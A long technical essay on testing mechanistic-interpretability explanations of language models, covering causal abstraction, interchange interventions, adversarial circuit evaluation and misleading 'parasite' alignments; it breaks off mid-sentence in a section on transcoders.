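In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, position determined the answer when it indicated a group at the very beginning or end of a list of 20. When it indicated a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, which suggests that the network represents middle positions only vaguely.

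The other two mechanisms make up for this. The model relies mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last in its group, as "tea" does in "Tim loves tea", and on the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first. A language model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches "Tim" it has no information about "tea" and can't label Tim as the person who loves it. The pattern recurred in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and the positional explanation got steadily worse for groups in the middle of the list as the lists grew.

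Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a high-level model that includes all three mechanisms. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) had already proposed combining several models for a network that computes differently on different inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored their model by the similarity between its predicted probabilities and the network's, defined as 1 minus the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance. The combined model scored 0.95. The purely positional model, which was the prevailing explanation, scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by assigning every group the same probability.

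It did so badly partly because it puts all its probability on one group, whereas the network often spreads its probability over neighbouring groups. A model that used only position, but blurred it in the middle of the list, scored about 0.76. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities over 150 swaps for each combination of positions before making the comparison. The combined model's 0.95 therefore measures how well it matches the network's average behaviour, and it doesn't necessarily predict 95% of individual answers.

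Length matters as well as the number of items. Putting irrelevant sentences between the groups changed the results little at first, even with ten times as many tokens. But with 10,000 tokens of padding, information about position almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

Puyin and colleagues applied bucketing to the positional explanation of the same Gemma model, using lists of ten groups. Only 24% of all pairs of inputs were interchangeable. The search found a group of inputs that were mostly questions about the first three positions or the last one. The inputs it left out were mostly questions about the fourth to the ninth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found the same pattern by plotting results for each position, but the search recovered it without supervision.

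A search through enough graphs could find a dense group by chance, but a large one is very unlikely to be a fluke. If lines joined 24% of the pairs at random among the 512 inputs in this experiment, the largest fully joined group would have seven or eight members. The classifier is a more direct check because it can select new inputs. Trusting the positional explanation for the first three places and the last is a simple rule, and the inputs it selected had an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features) reached 98%.

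Anyone can state the simple rule about places in a sentence and apply it before running the network. The better classifier needs the network's internal state, and readers can't learn much from a list of feature weights about which prompts to distrust. The difference between the classifiers is larger when swaps must work in both directions. Of the pairs that the simple rule selected, 81% were interchangeable, compared with 97% for the better classifier.

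Throughout these tests, the network answered more than 98% of the prompts correctly. It retrieved the right word from the middle of the list in ways the positional explanation leaves out, so the explanation's failure couldn't be seen from the answers.

### When a group contains nothing to change

A high score inside a group is evidence for an explanation only if the variable takes different values within that group. It does in the entity-binding group, which contains questions about four different places. Most swaps inside this group should therefore change the answer, and they do.

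Puyin and colleagues' third experiment is more doubtful. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B completes prompts such as "People in Paris speak", and looked for activations that represent the city's language separately from its country, continent, time zone and coordinates. A version of distributed alignment search trained for this purpose found a candidate, but the candidate's IIA was only 14.3% on new pairs of cities, and about 10% of the pairs in the graph were interchangeable.

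Bucketing divided the cities into an English-speaking group, a Spanish-speaking group and a remainder. IIA was about 98% within each of the first two groups. Puyin and colleagues conclude that the candidate preserves some coarse information about these languages but doesn't represent language in general. The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but the 98% is weak evidence for the first half because it comes from swapping cities that share a language, which leaves the predicted language unchanged. Activations with no influence on the language would pass nearly all of these tests and fail nearly all the tests that swap cities across languages, which is roughly what happened.

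The experiment shows clearly where the explanation fails, but it doesn't establish that the explanation works for English and Spanish. A classifier also reproduced the groups with 90% accuracy, which shows that the network's activations distinguish English-speaking cities from others, but not that the candidate activations control the answer.

### Structures outside the training data

In the experiments so far, researchers tested explanations on the same kind of input they had used to find them. In an earlier paper, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues examined what happens when the inputs change. They trained small networks to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To do this, a network has to find the most recent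 bracket that is still open. It does so using attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens each token draws information from.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention mechanism, as researchers often do before trying to interpret it. One method records the mechanism's activations on 1,000 training strings and keeps only the few directions along which they vary most. The researchers counted how often the simplified network and the original made the same prediction.

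When the simplified copy kept only four directions, it agreed with the original network on nearly 100% of strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, even if the bracket types were different. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy often disagreed with it. A copy with eight directions also failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, just beyond those in the training data, although the original often succeeded there.

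The discarded directions varied little on the training strings but mattered on harder ones. One of the strongest directions encoded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. This helps a lot in finding a bracket's partner in a shallow string, but a deeper string contains more brackets with the same parity, so finding the partner requires finer distinctions. Selecting features by how much they vary on familiar inputs tends to discard those that matter only on unfamiliar inputs.

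Simplified models can also be more accurate than the network they describe. Another method left the directions unchanged but made each token attend only to the highest-scoring earlier token, instead of several. This copy matched the network on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated the network. The emulators that corrupted Altered Space failed in a similar way, because their graphics chip worked as its designers had intended.

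Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with somewhat larger networks that predict the next character of computer code, training them on Java and testing them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement was lower on the new languages, especially for predictions that require an exact operation, such as closing a bracket or repeating an earlier name. In one network, simplifying one copying component cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Agreement fell less for spaces and standard keywords, probably because the nearby text is enough to predict them. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, so an input can differ from the training data without making an explanation fail.

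### Prompts that break the algorithm's assumptions

If an explanation is an algorithm, a researcher can work out which inputs the algorithm couldn't handle and try those. The best-known case involves a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences that mention John and Mary, repeat John's name, and break off at "gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". According to their explanation, the circuit lists the names, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

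This algorithm has no name left to output if both names occur twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) created such prompts by adding the sentence "Mary was happy" in the middle. In another version, Mary occurs three times and John twice. They compared the full network with the circuit alone, which they isolated by replacing all signals outside it with averages. They measured the logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of Mary's probability to John's.

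| Prompt | Network | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the circuit favours Mary exactly as strongly as the network does. When Mary occurs three times, the network's average corresponds to a 77% preference for Mary over John, and the circuit's to 96%. The circuit's algorithm should fail on these inputs, but the circuit gets the right answer with more confidence than the network.

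Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test itself. One part of the circuit detects repeated names, and the original researchers had kept only one route into it, from the second mention of John. The other routes hardly matter on the original prompts, where John is the only repeated name. On the new prompts Mary is repeated too, but the detector can't detect this without those routes, so the circuit suppresses John every time. In the full network, an important component divides its attention between John and Mary, which makes the network less confident.

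They then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits contained every component of the original and shared 92% and 85% of their connections with it. So the list of components carried over well to the new prompts, but the three-step algorithm and the isolated circuit did not. An interpretability claim usually includes all three, and results on altered prompts can refute one without refuting the others.

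### Searching for the worst input

The altered prompts came from thinking about the algorithm. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead searched through ordinary prompts for the ones on which a circuit does worst. They tested the John and Mary circuit, a circuit that completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year, and a circuit that predicts which parameter a piece of Python documentation will describe next.

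For each circuit, they ran a million pairs of prompts, with the second prompt in each pair supplying the replacement signals for everything outside the circuit. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's probabilities and the network's. The results below come from pairs matched as in the original studies. In the names task, for example, both prompts mention the same place and object.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
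|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python parameters | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the network is almost certain of a name, a divergence of 8.83 means the circuit gives that name a probability of about 1 in 7,000. The maximum for the names circuit is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, so the mean does not reveal it. The prompts that cause these failures look harmless. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The network predicts Stephen as the recipient, but the circuit predicts Jacob.

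Eight of the ten worst prompts for this circuit involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which are three of the eight objects in the dataset. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their results for each object support a connection, but they didn't identify those parts. The giver is called Rachel in four of the same ten prompts. Patterns in so few prompts can arise by chance, so they need testing on new prompts before anyone relies on them.

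The years circuit performed much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its first choice was always a permissible year. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any prompt to supply the replacement signals, the worst cases involved years such as 1694, which leave very few later years in the century. A researcher could have predicted these failures from the task. Allowing any prompt also raised the average divergence of the names circuit from 0.59 to 5.15, even though the algorithm does not use places or objects.

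They also calculated that about 1,050 independent combinations are enough for such a search to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. The limit is the value just above the 99.5% mark in the sorted results. But this method puts no limit on the worst 1% of cases.

A circuit that matches the network on one prompt may still be wrong about similar ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can compute a very different function from the network and happen to agree with it at one input. Adding more of the network's connections to the circuit can increase the error on that input while bringing the circuit closer to the network overall. Emulators had the same problem with Pinball Fantasies when developers fixed only some of the emulators' errors.

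### Rare words, and circuits that only look different

Not every unusual kind of input has its own mechanism, although these results might suggest so. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that rare words share a mechanism with common ones. They used a copying task in which the network sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They divided the tokens into four bands by how often each occurs in the training data, and added a mixed sample. They then ran an automated search for a circuit three times in each of these five conditions, in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

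The 75 circuits used different connections in different bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but the search had apparently picked different routes from a set of interchangeable ones. Repeated searches within the same band also gave different circuits. Connections found only with rare tokens helped on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common tokens worked too.

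A negative result like this could mean the tests were too weak. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks on a task with two rules, where one cue calls for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorised pair. They confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy, and they didn't measure specialisation among the features inside a component.

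The result also shows that finding different circuits for two input regimes is weak evidence that the regimes really differ, since two searches within the same regime can find circuits that differ as much. Swapping activations between the regimes tests the claim directly. By that test, how the network retrieves a word changes with position in a long list but not with word frequency in the copying task.

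### Explanations that survive the shift

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that explanations can remain useful on unfamiliar inputs, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tested whether an explanation found on ordinary inputs can predict when the network will make mistakes on altered ones. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: the names task, checking whether a price lies in a range, recalling a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. They changed the inputs in ten ways that left the correct method the same, for example by adding typing errors or replacing American names with those of Chinese poets.

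Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, is a form of interchange intervention. In the names task, the key variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the network answers an altered prompt with the second name. Huang and colleagues copy the activations that should hold this variable into the network's runs on several ordinary prompts that it is known to handle correctly. If the network then gives the second name for those prompts, the variable is working as usual, and they predict that its answer to the altered prompt is right. Otherwise, they predict a mistake.

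Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. With the Chinese names, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 at picking out the mistakes, compared with 0.767 for the network's own confidence in its answers.

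One series of tests made the change increasingly disruptive. Each prompt gave two example cities in the same country, each paired with that country's name, and then asked about a city in a different country. The network was right on 90% of ordinary prompts.

| Country in the examples | Network's accuracy | Score from confidence | Score from counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
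| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

The two methods predict the network's mistakes equally well while it is performing normally. As its performance worsens, its confidence becomes a poor predictor of mistakes, but the test based on the explanation stays accurate.

This is good evidence that the variables are real and matter beyond the inputs on which researchers found them. It doesn't show that the high-level model matches the network on all the altered inputs, but the method doesn't require such a match. The method uses failed swaps as warnings, which works because, in these tasks, the network usually went wrong when it stopped using its normal mechanism.

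In entity binding, by contrast, the network stops relying on position in the middle of a list and still gets the answer right, so the same test applied to position alone would probably raise many false alarms. The benefit also depends on how much the explanation covers. For exam questions with an added distracting option, counterfactual simulation scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for confidence. The high-level model for that task describes how the network selects an option but leaves out the law or algebra needed to know which option is right.

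Huang and colleagues also compared these scores with IIA on ordinary inputs. Alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted mistakes better, but this relation did not hold when IIA was close to 1. Some alignments in early layers had a very high IIA but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the network computes the aligned variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

### What to test first

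A researcher with limited time could start with these inputs, roughly in this order:

1. Pairs of inputs on which the proposed variable and its closest rival have different values. In the logic puzzle, $o_3$ passed for the full answer until the swaps included pairs that differed in the conjunction.
2. Pairs for which the explanation predicts a changed output. Without them, the 98% for English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities says almost nothing.
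3. Longer lists than the original study used, with questions about the middle. The positional account of entity binding worked for two or three groups and explained about a fifth of the answers in the middle of twenty.
4. Prompts that the proposed algorithm can't solve, such as those that repeat both names.
5. New structures as well as new words. Simplified bracket networks coped with unfamiliar bracket types in familiar patterns and failed on unfamiliar patterns.
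6. Changes to details that the explanation treats as irrelevant, followed by a search for the worst cases. The object that Jacob gives should make no difference to the names circuit, but the circuit does especially badly with kisses and necklaces.

Testing rare words is less urgent, at least for simple copying. In that task, rare words changed the circuits that the search returned, but the tests detected no change in the computation.

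## Can an abstraction match the network for the wrong reason?

An explanation could pass every test on that list and still be wrong about the network. In 2017, some crude emulators apparently ran Pinball Fantasies because their errors cancelled out, so running the game was no evidence that they imitated the console well. Similarly, a close match between an explanation and a network doesn't show that the match comes from what the network does.

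An abstraction can match the network for the wrong reason mainly because researchers usually train the alignment to make swaps have the effects that the high-level model predicts. A flexible enough alignment can produce those effects by itself, whatever the network computes.

### Alignments that work as lookup tables

Distributed alignment search originally only rotated the activations before each swap, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible transformation of them, however complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that when all such transformations are allowed, and under a few other conditions, any algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it.

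The proof constructs an alignment that works like a lookup table. In a simplified version for the three-digit adder, suppose the network adds b + c first, but according to the explanation, it computes S = a + b. There are a thousand inputs, so a given layer has a thousand patterns of activity. The alignment translates each pattern into two copies of the input's three digits, read as a number. The input (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123), and (4, 5, 6) becomes (456, 456). The first number can stand for S, because adding its first two digits gives S.

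Copying the first number from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) gives the pair (456, 123). No input produces that pair, so the alignment can translate it back into any activations we like. The explanation predicts 9 + 3 = 12, so we choose activations that make the rest of the network output 12. We can do the same for all 999,000 mixed pairs. The explanation then predicts the output correctly after every swap because we did the sums ourselves when we chose the activations, even though the network never computes a + b.

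The conditions ensure that such a table exists. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so that no information about the input is lost. Every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer, and it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic but acknowledge exceptions to the second and third.

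### What happens when researchers train such alignments

A proof that an alignment exists doesn't show that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore returned to the task with four objects and replaced the rotation with a more flexible alignment, a small reversible neural network. With rotations, the two good explanations scored much lower in the network's third layer than in the first, which a researcher would normally take as evidence about where the network holds the variables. With the flexible alignment, both explanations scored close to 100% in every layer, so the scores no longer helped locate the variables. The flexible alignment also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

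They got a stronger result on a version of the names task, using language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, and it outputs the other person's name. Only the two largest language models learn this task when trained, but with a flexible alignment, the high-level model reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on untrained language models of every size.

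In those experiments the network either hadn't learned the task or had learned it in some unknown way. Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. For any statements p, q and r, the formulas (p ∧ q) ∨ (q ∧ r) and q ∧ (p ∨ r) have the same truth value but different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula's steps and another to use the second's. With linear alignments in the layer trained for this, each network matched its own formula perfectly and the other formula in only about 75% or 65% of swaps. With flexible alignments the difference almost disappeared, so a researcher who used only those couldn't have told which formula each network used.

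In practice, even flexible alignments did not make every explanation match the network. In the four-object task, the explanation that stores only the first object's identity stayed near 50% with every type of alignment. Sutter and colleagues think their alignment network was too small to find the solution that the theorem guarantees, so the failure may reflect the size of the alignment network rather than the network under study.

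### New names expose the table

In the names experiment, the training and test data for the alignment shared no sentences, but they did share names. When Sutter and colleagues fixed this weakness by using separate sets of names, they could no longer find a working alignment for the random 410-million-parameter network. The earlier alignment had probably memorised how that network encodes particular names. On the trained network, the flexible alignment still scored 100% with new names, and a linear one scored reasonably well.

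Testing on new names is therefore a good way to catch a lookup table, but it doesn't settle which alignments researchers should allow, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who allow only linear alignments will miss any variable that the network stores in a curved form, and the helix that represents numbers in some language models suggests that such forms exist. But if they allow curved forms in general, a high score is no longer evidence that the network implements the abstraction.

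Researchers faced the same choice with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable instead of reading it. Proposed solutions included measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear alignments where there is reason to expect variables to be stored linearly.

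They found one hint in favour of linear alignments. As the largest Pythia model learned the names task, the linear alignment's score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did, whereas the most flexible alignment scored almost perfectly throughout. They admit they can't turn this into a formal argument. The linear alignment also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may itself have learned part of the task.

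### Linear alignments and dormant directions

Linear alignments can't store an arbitrary table, but they can still connect parts of a network that are normally unrelated. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed this in trained language models. It builds on a dispute about subspace patching, an interchange intervention on one or more chosen directions in a layer's activations.

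In 2024, Makelov, Lange and colleagues described an illusion that such swaps can create, which requires two directions. The first distinguishes two kinds of input, but later layers don't use it. The second is dormant, meaning it doesn't distinguish the inputs but would change the output if activated.

For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates, and its activation is (−1, 0) on the base input and (1, 0) on the source input. Later layers read only the second coordinate, which is 0 on every ordinary input. If a researcher replaces the base activation's component along the direction (1, 1) with the source's, the base activation moves to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. The replacement has created a link between the first coordinate and the output, which makes it look as if the network normally uses the first coordinate to choose its answer.

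Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in the same year, though Geiger was also an author of the paper they were answering. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, a genuine representation can lie at an angle to the directions that later layers ignore, so a swap isn't wrong merely because it uses an ignored direction. Suppose a network writes a variable along the diagonal, giving (−1, −1) for one kind of input and (1, 1) for the other, and later layers read only the second coordinate. A swap along the diagonal then changes the variable just as the network does, even though the change in the first coordinate has no effect.

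The reply is right about that network. But the network's second coordinate varies with the input in ordinary runs, whereas in the illusion it stays constant until the researcher intervenes. This suggests checking whether the direction that changes the output is active on ordinary inputs. Parasite features show why that check isn't enough.

### A gender neuron that does nothing

A parasite feature also combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with one that changes the output, but both can be active in ordinary runs. Sutter and colleagues introduce the idea with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and give it no outgoing connections. The new model produces the same output as the original on every input.

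An alignment can also appear to support the absurd explanation that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. The alignment can combine the idle neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Copying the combined value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the model write "The man next to the counter are". The explanation predicts this effect, although the model never uses gender to choose this verb.

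Sutter and colleagues call the direction that separates the inputs the discriminative direction, and the one that changes the output the steering direction. When the two are at right angles, a linear alignment can be built so that a swap moves the base along the steering direction by

$$k\,(g_{\text{source}}-g_{\text{base}}),$$

where $g$ is the position along the discriminative direction and $k$ is a multiplier that the alignment is free to choose.

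Suppose masculine and feminine subjects are 2 apart along the gender direction, and subjects of the same gender differ by at most 0.1. Every sentence has a singular subject and sits at −3 on the number direction, and the model writes a plural verb when that value is above 0. With $k=2$, copying a feminine value into a masculine sentence moves the sentence by $2k=4$ along the number direction, from −3 to 1, so the verb becomes plural. Copying between two masculine sentences moves the receiving sentence by at most $0.1k=0.2$, so the verb stays singular. Any $k$ between 1.5 and 30 gives the same verbs.

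The general theorem has the same form. A suitable $k$ exists if the two kinds of input form tight, well-separated clusters along one direction and ordinary activations stay far enough from the boundary along the other. These conditions don't require the two directions to be connected in the network. But to pass in full, the explanation must also agree with the network's ordinary outputs.

A rotation can't magnify a difference in this way. In the example, it can transfer at most half of the gender difference, which moves the sentence from −3 to −2 and leaves the verb singular. Rotations are therefore safer, but Sutter and colleagues prove in a second theorem that rotations also find parasite features under stricter conditions.

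### Agreement and addition in real models

Sutter and colleagues used alignments only slightly more flexible than rotations to look for parasites in trained models. Each alignment rotates the activations, applies a linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates, and then swaps one of them.

They first tested the absurd explanation of verb agreement, using 400 training pairs and 50 new test pairs. Many continuations of a sentence are grammatical, so they measured how much a swap raised the odds of the verb form that the explanation predicts. The alignments worked well in Pythia-1B, clearly better than rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best alignment raised the odds about 17-fold, compared with about eightfold for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the best alignment of each type raised the odds about twelvefold, so the original method's rotations were enough to produce the effect in that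 model.

This explanation is easy to reject because it also predicts that the models normally write "The woman next to the counter are". The second experiment is more worrying because it concerns an explanation that researchers had seriously proposed. In a benchmark of interpretability methods, they suggested that a language model may add two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether to carry a one. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but they couldn't find the variable using rotations.

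Sutter and colleagues found an alignment that seemed to locate the missing carry variable. In one example, the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. Copying the supposed carry variable from the source to the base should change the base's answer from 91 to 81. They trained the alignment on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others. In the twentieth layer, which did best, such swaps succeeded almost every time, so by the usual standard they had found the variable.

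### How to recognise a parasite

Three checks made them doubt it. In the first, they moved sums to many points in the alignment's two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. If the model used the carry variable, sums that need a carry should lie in the region where the model adds ten, and the others in the region where it doesn't. Instead, all the ordinary sums lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The two kinds of sum differed along one diagonal, while the regions that raised or lowered the answer by ten lay along the other. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the same kind of map showed each kind of sentence inside the region for its own verb form.

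In the second check, they removed both dimensions from the activations and let the model finish the sum. This reverses the test of omitted parts, which disturbs everything except the proposed variables. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. About 45% of random two-digit sums involve a carry, so if the model depended on these dimensions for carrying, it should have made many more mistakes. Sutter and colleagues caution, however, that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

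The third check tested whether the same alignment method could make the carry direction change the answer by amounts that make no arithmetic sense. New alignments were trained in which changing the carry should raise or lower the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by ten. All nine succeeded in at least 96.6% of swaps. Carrying a one has nothing to do with adding 3 or 7 to the answer, so a method that can fit those explanations can't establish the one about ten.

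I would be wrong to treat these checks as equally strong.

The nine silly alignments show that a high score is uninformative here, but they might also exist in a model with a genuine carry variable. Removing the two dimensions gives more direct evidence, because it tests whether the model depends on them when nothing is swapped. Even so, the result counts only against this candidate. As Sutter and colleagues note, the model may still have a carry variable stored in a form that linear alignments can't find.

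The definition of a parasite is also imprecise, because it requires the two directions to be causally independent, a phrase Sutter and colleagues use informally. They offer as signs of independence either that the directions represent unrelated things, such as gender and number, or that moving along one doesn't affect the other's influence on the output. The first sign doesn't help with addition, because carrying affects the tens digit, so the verdict there depends on the geometry and on the effect of removing the dimensions.

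Checking for unusual activations after a swap may not help either. A steering direction can be active in ordinary runs, so the swap may produce activations that are common on other inputs but don't normally occur on these.

### Inputs that leave rival explanations standing

A wrong explanation can also pass without a flexible alignment. Sutter and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues that several algorithms can be aligned with the same network, and that one algorithm can be aligned with different parts of it. This is harmless when one explanation is a coarser version of another, but two explanations that name different causes can't both describe the mechanism.

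A small causal model shows how an abstraction can match the network for the wrong reason. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. One internal unit copies $x_1$ and determines the output. Another copies $x_2$ but affects nothing else in the model. Suppose the two inputs are always equal, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

An explanation in which $x_2$ sets the internal unit that determines the output gives the right output in both cases. It also matches the model under every intervention on that unit. For example, if we set the unit to 1 on the input (0, 0), the explanation and the model both output 1. But the explanation is wrong about which input sets the unit. The input (1, 0) would reveal the mistake, because the model outputs 1 and the explanation predicts 0.

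In the logic puzzle, two variables usually agreed, and the few exceptions lowered the score. Here there are no exceptions, so the score is perfect. A researcher could restrict the explanation to cases where $x_1=x_2$. Its predictions would then be correct, but it would still be wrong about which input matters.

Adding (1, 0) and (0, 1) settles this case, but no finite set of inputs can rule out every rival. Someone can always construct a second network that behaves identically on that set but has a special rule for one input outside it. To conclude anything about untested inputs, a researcher has to assume something about how networks generalise.

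### Which alignments should count?

The best defence of causal abstraction, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by Geiger and colleagues, accepts that the formal definition is too permissive for some purposes. It compares the lookup-table theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that simple definitions of computation are trivial. They argued that with a suitable mapping, almost any physical system would count as running almost any program. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the mapping to respect cause and effect, but the theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough by itself.

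Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circuit for the four-object task. One unit, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. Another, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. A reversible translation turns this circuit into the familiar algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. It determines whether the second pair matches by checking whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. But the intervention "treat the first pair as matching" requires rewriting the rule for $D_2$ so that it uses only the second pair, not just setting a value.

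Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the circuit really uses the algorithm if the aim is only to explain and control one precisely defined behaviour. The translation specifies how to change one high-level variable while leaving the others alone, and they regard such control as central to causal explanation. They concede that the required changes may be too complicated for anyone to find. Another difficulty is that whoever builds a lookup table must already know the answer each swap should give. The control it provides comes from the high-level model, so we learn little about the network from it.

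Geiger and colleagues' stronger argument is that an alignment is more useful if it continues to work on inputs that weren't used to find it. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and correctly judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. If the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state that seemed to mean "same" had a narrower meaning. Geiger and colleagues expect an alignment to work on new inputs when it follows the network's own way of representing things, and they suggest that this may justify preferring linear alignments. They don't give a fixed rule for which mappings are admissible, and they expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks.

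This defence answers the lookup-table objection fairly well. The trained Pythia model's alignment held on new names, while the random model's failed. The successful predictions of mistakes on altered inputs also came from linear alignments. Testing generalisation also handles the case of the two inputs that are always equal, provided they differ in some of the new examples.

Geiger and colleagues' paper doesn't address parasites because it came before *Parasite Features*. In another experiment in *Parasite Features*, Llama-3.1-8B judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The alignment used the topic, food or entertainment, to control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. Even on test sentences with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, swaps between the two topics made the intended label about 37 times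 more likely relative to the other label. The parasite carried over to new words because both of its directions are real features of the model, and only the connection between them is false.

Geiger and colleagues also list three conditions for an internal state to represent something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. The idle gender neuron carries information, but the model doesn't use it to choose a verb. However, Geiger and colleagues judge use after translating the system into new variables, and in the translated model, gender does control the verb. They say that even their odd circuit meets all three conditions. The second condition excludes parasites like this one only if "use" refers to what the network does in ordinary runs. A researcher can test for that kind of use by removing the proposed variable and checking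 whether the network starts to make the mistakes that the explanation predicts.

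## How faithful are the simplified models built for large language models?

Every explanation tested so far covered a narrow behaviour, and a researcher usually proposed its variables in advance. Nobody can propose variables for everything a large language model does. Researchers therefore also train simplified models meant to work on any text, then try to work out what the variables mean. Such a model can have millions of variables and still leave a quarter of the activity it imitates unexplained.

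### Rewriting activations as features

Single neurons often make poor variables because many respond to several unrelated things. A common theory, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers try to separate the concepts with dictionary learning, which trains an auxiliary network to rewrite activations in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

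The auxiliary network has an encoder, which turns a list of activations $x$ into feature strengths $a$, and a decoder, which multiplies each active feature's strength by a fixed vector and adds up the results:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x),\qquad \hat{t}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a.$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the stronger positive values and sets the rest to zero, so most features are inactive. Training brings $\hat{t}$ close to a target $t$ while keeping few features active. The reconstruction error is $t-\hat{t}$.

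In a sparse autoencoder the target is $x$ itself, so the features describe what the network represents at one point. A transcoder imitates a computation instead. Each layer of a language model contains an attention mechanism and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes one token at a time. A transcoder takes what enters the MLP as $x$ and what leaves it as $t$, so it can stand in for the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Its reconstruction of the output $y^{\ell}$ of layer $\ell$ is

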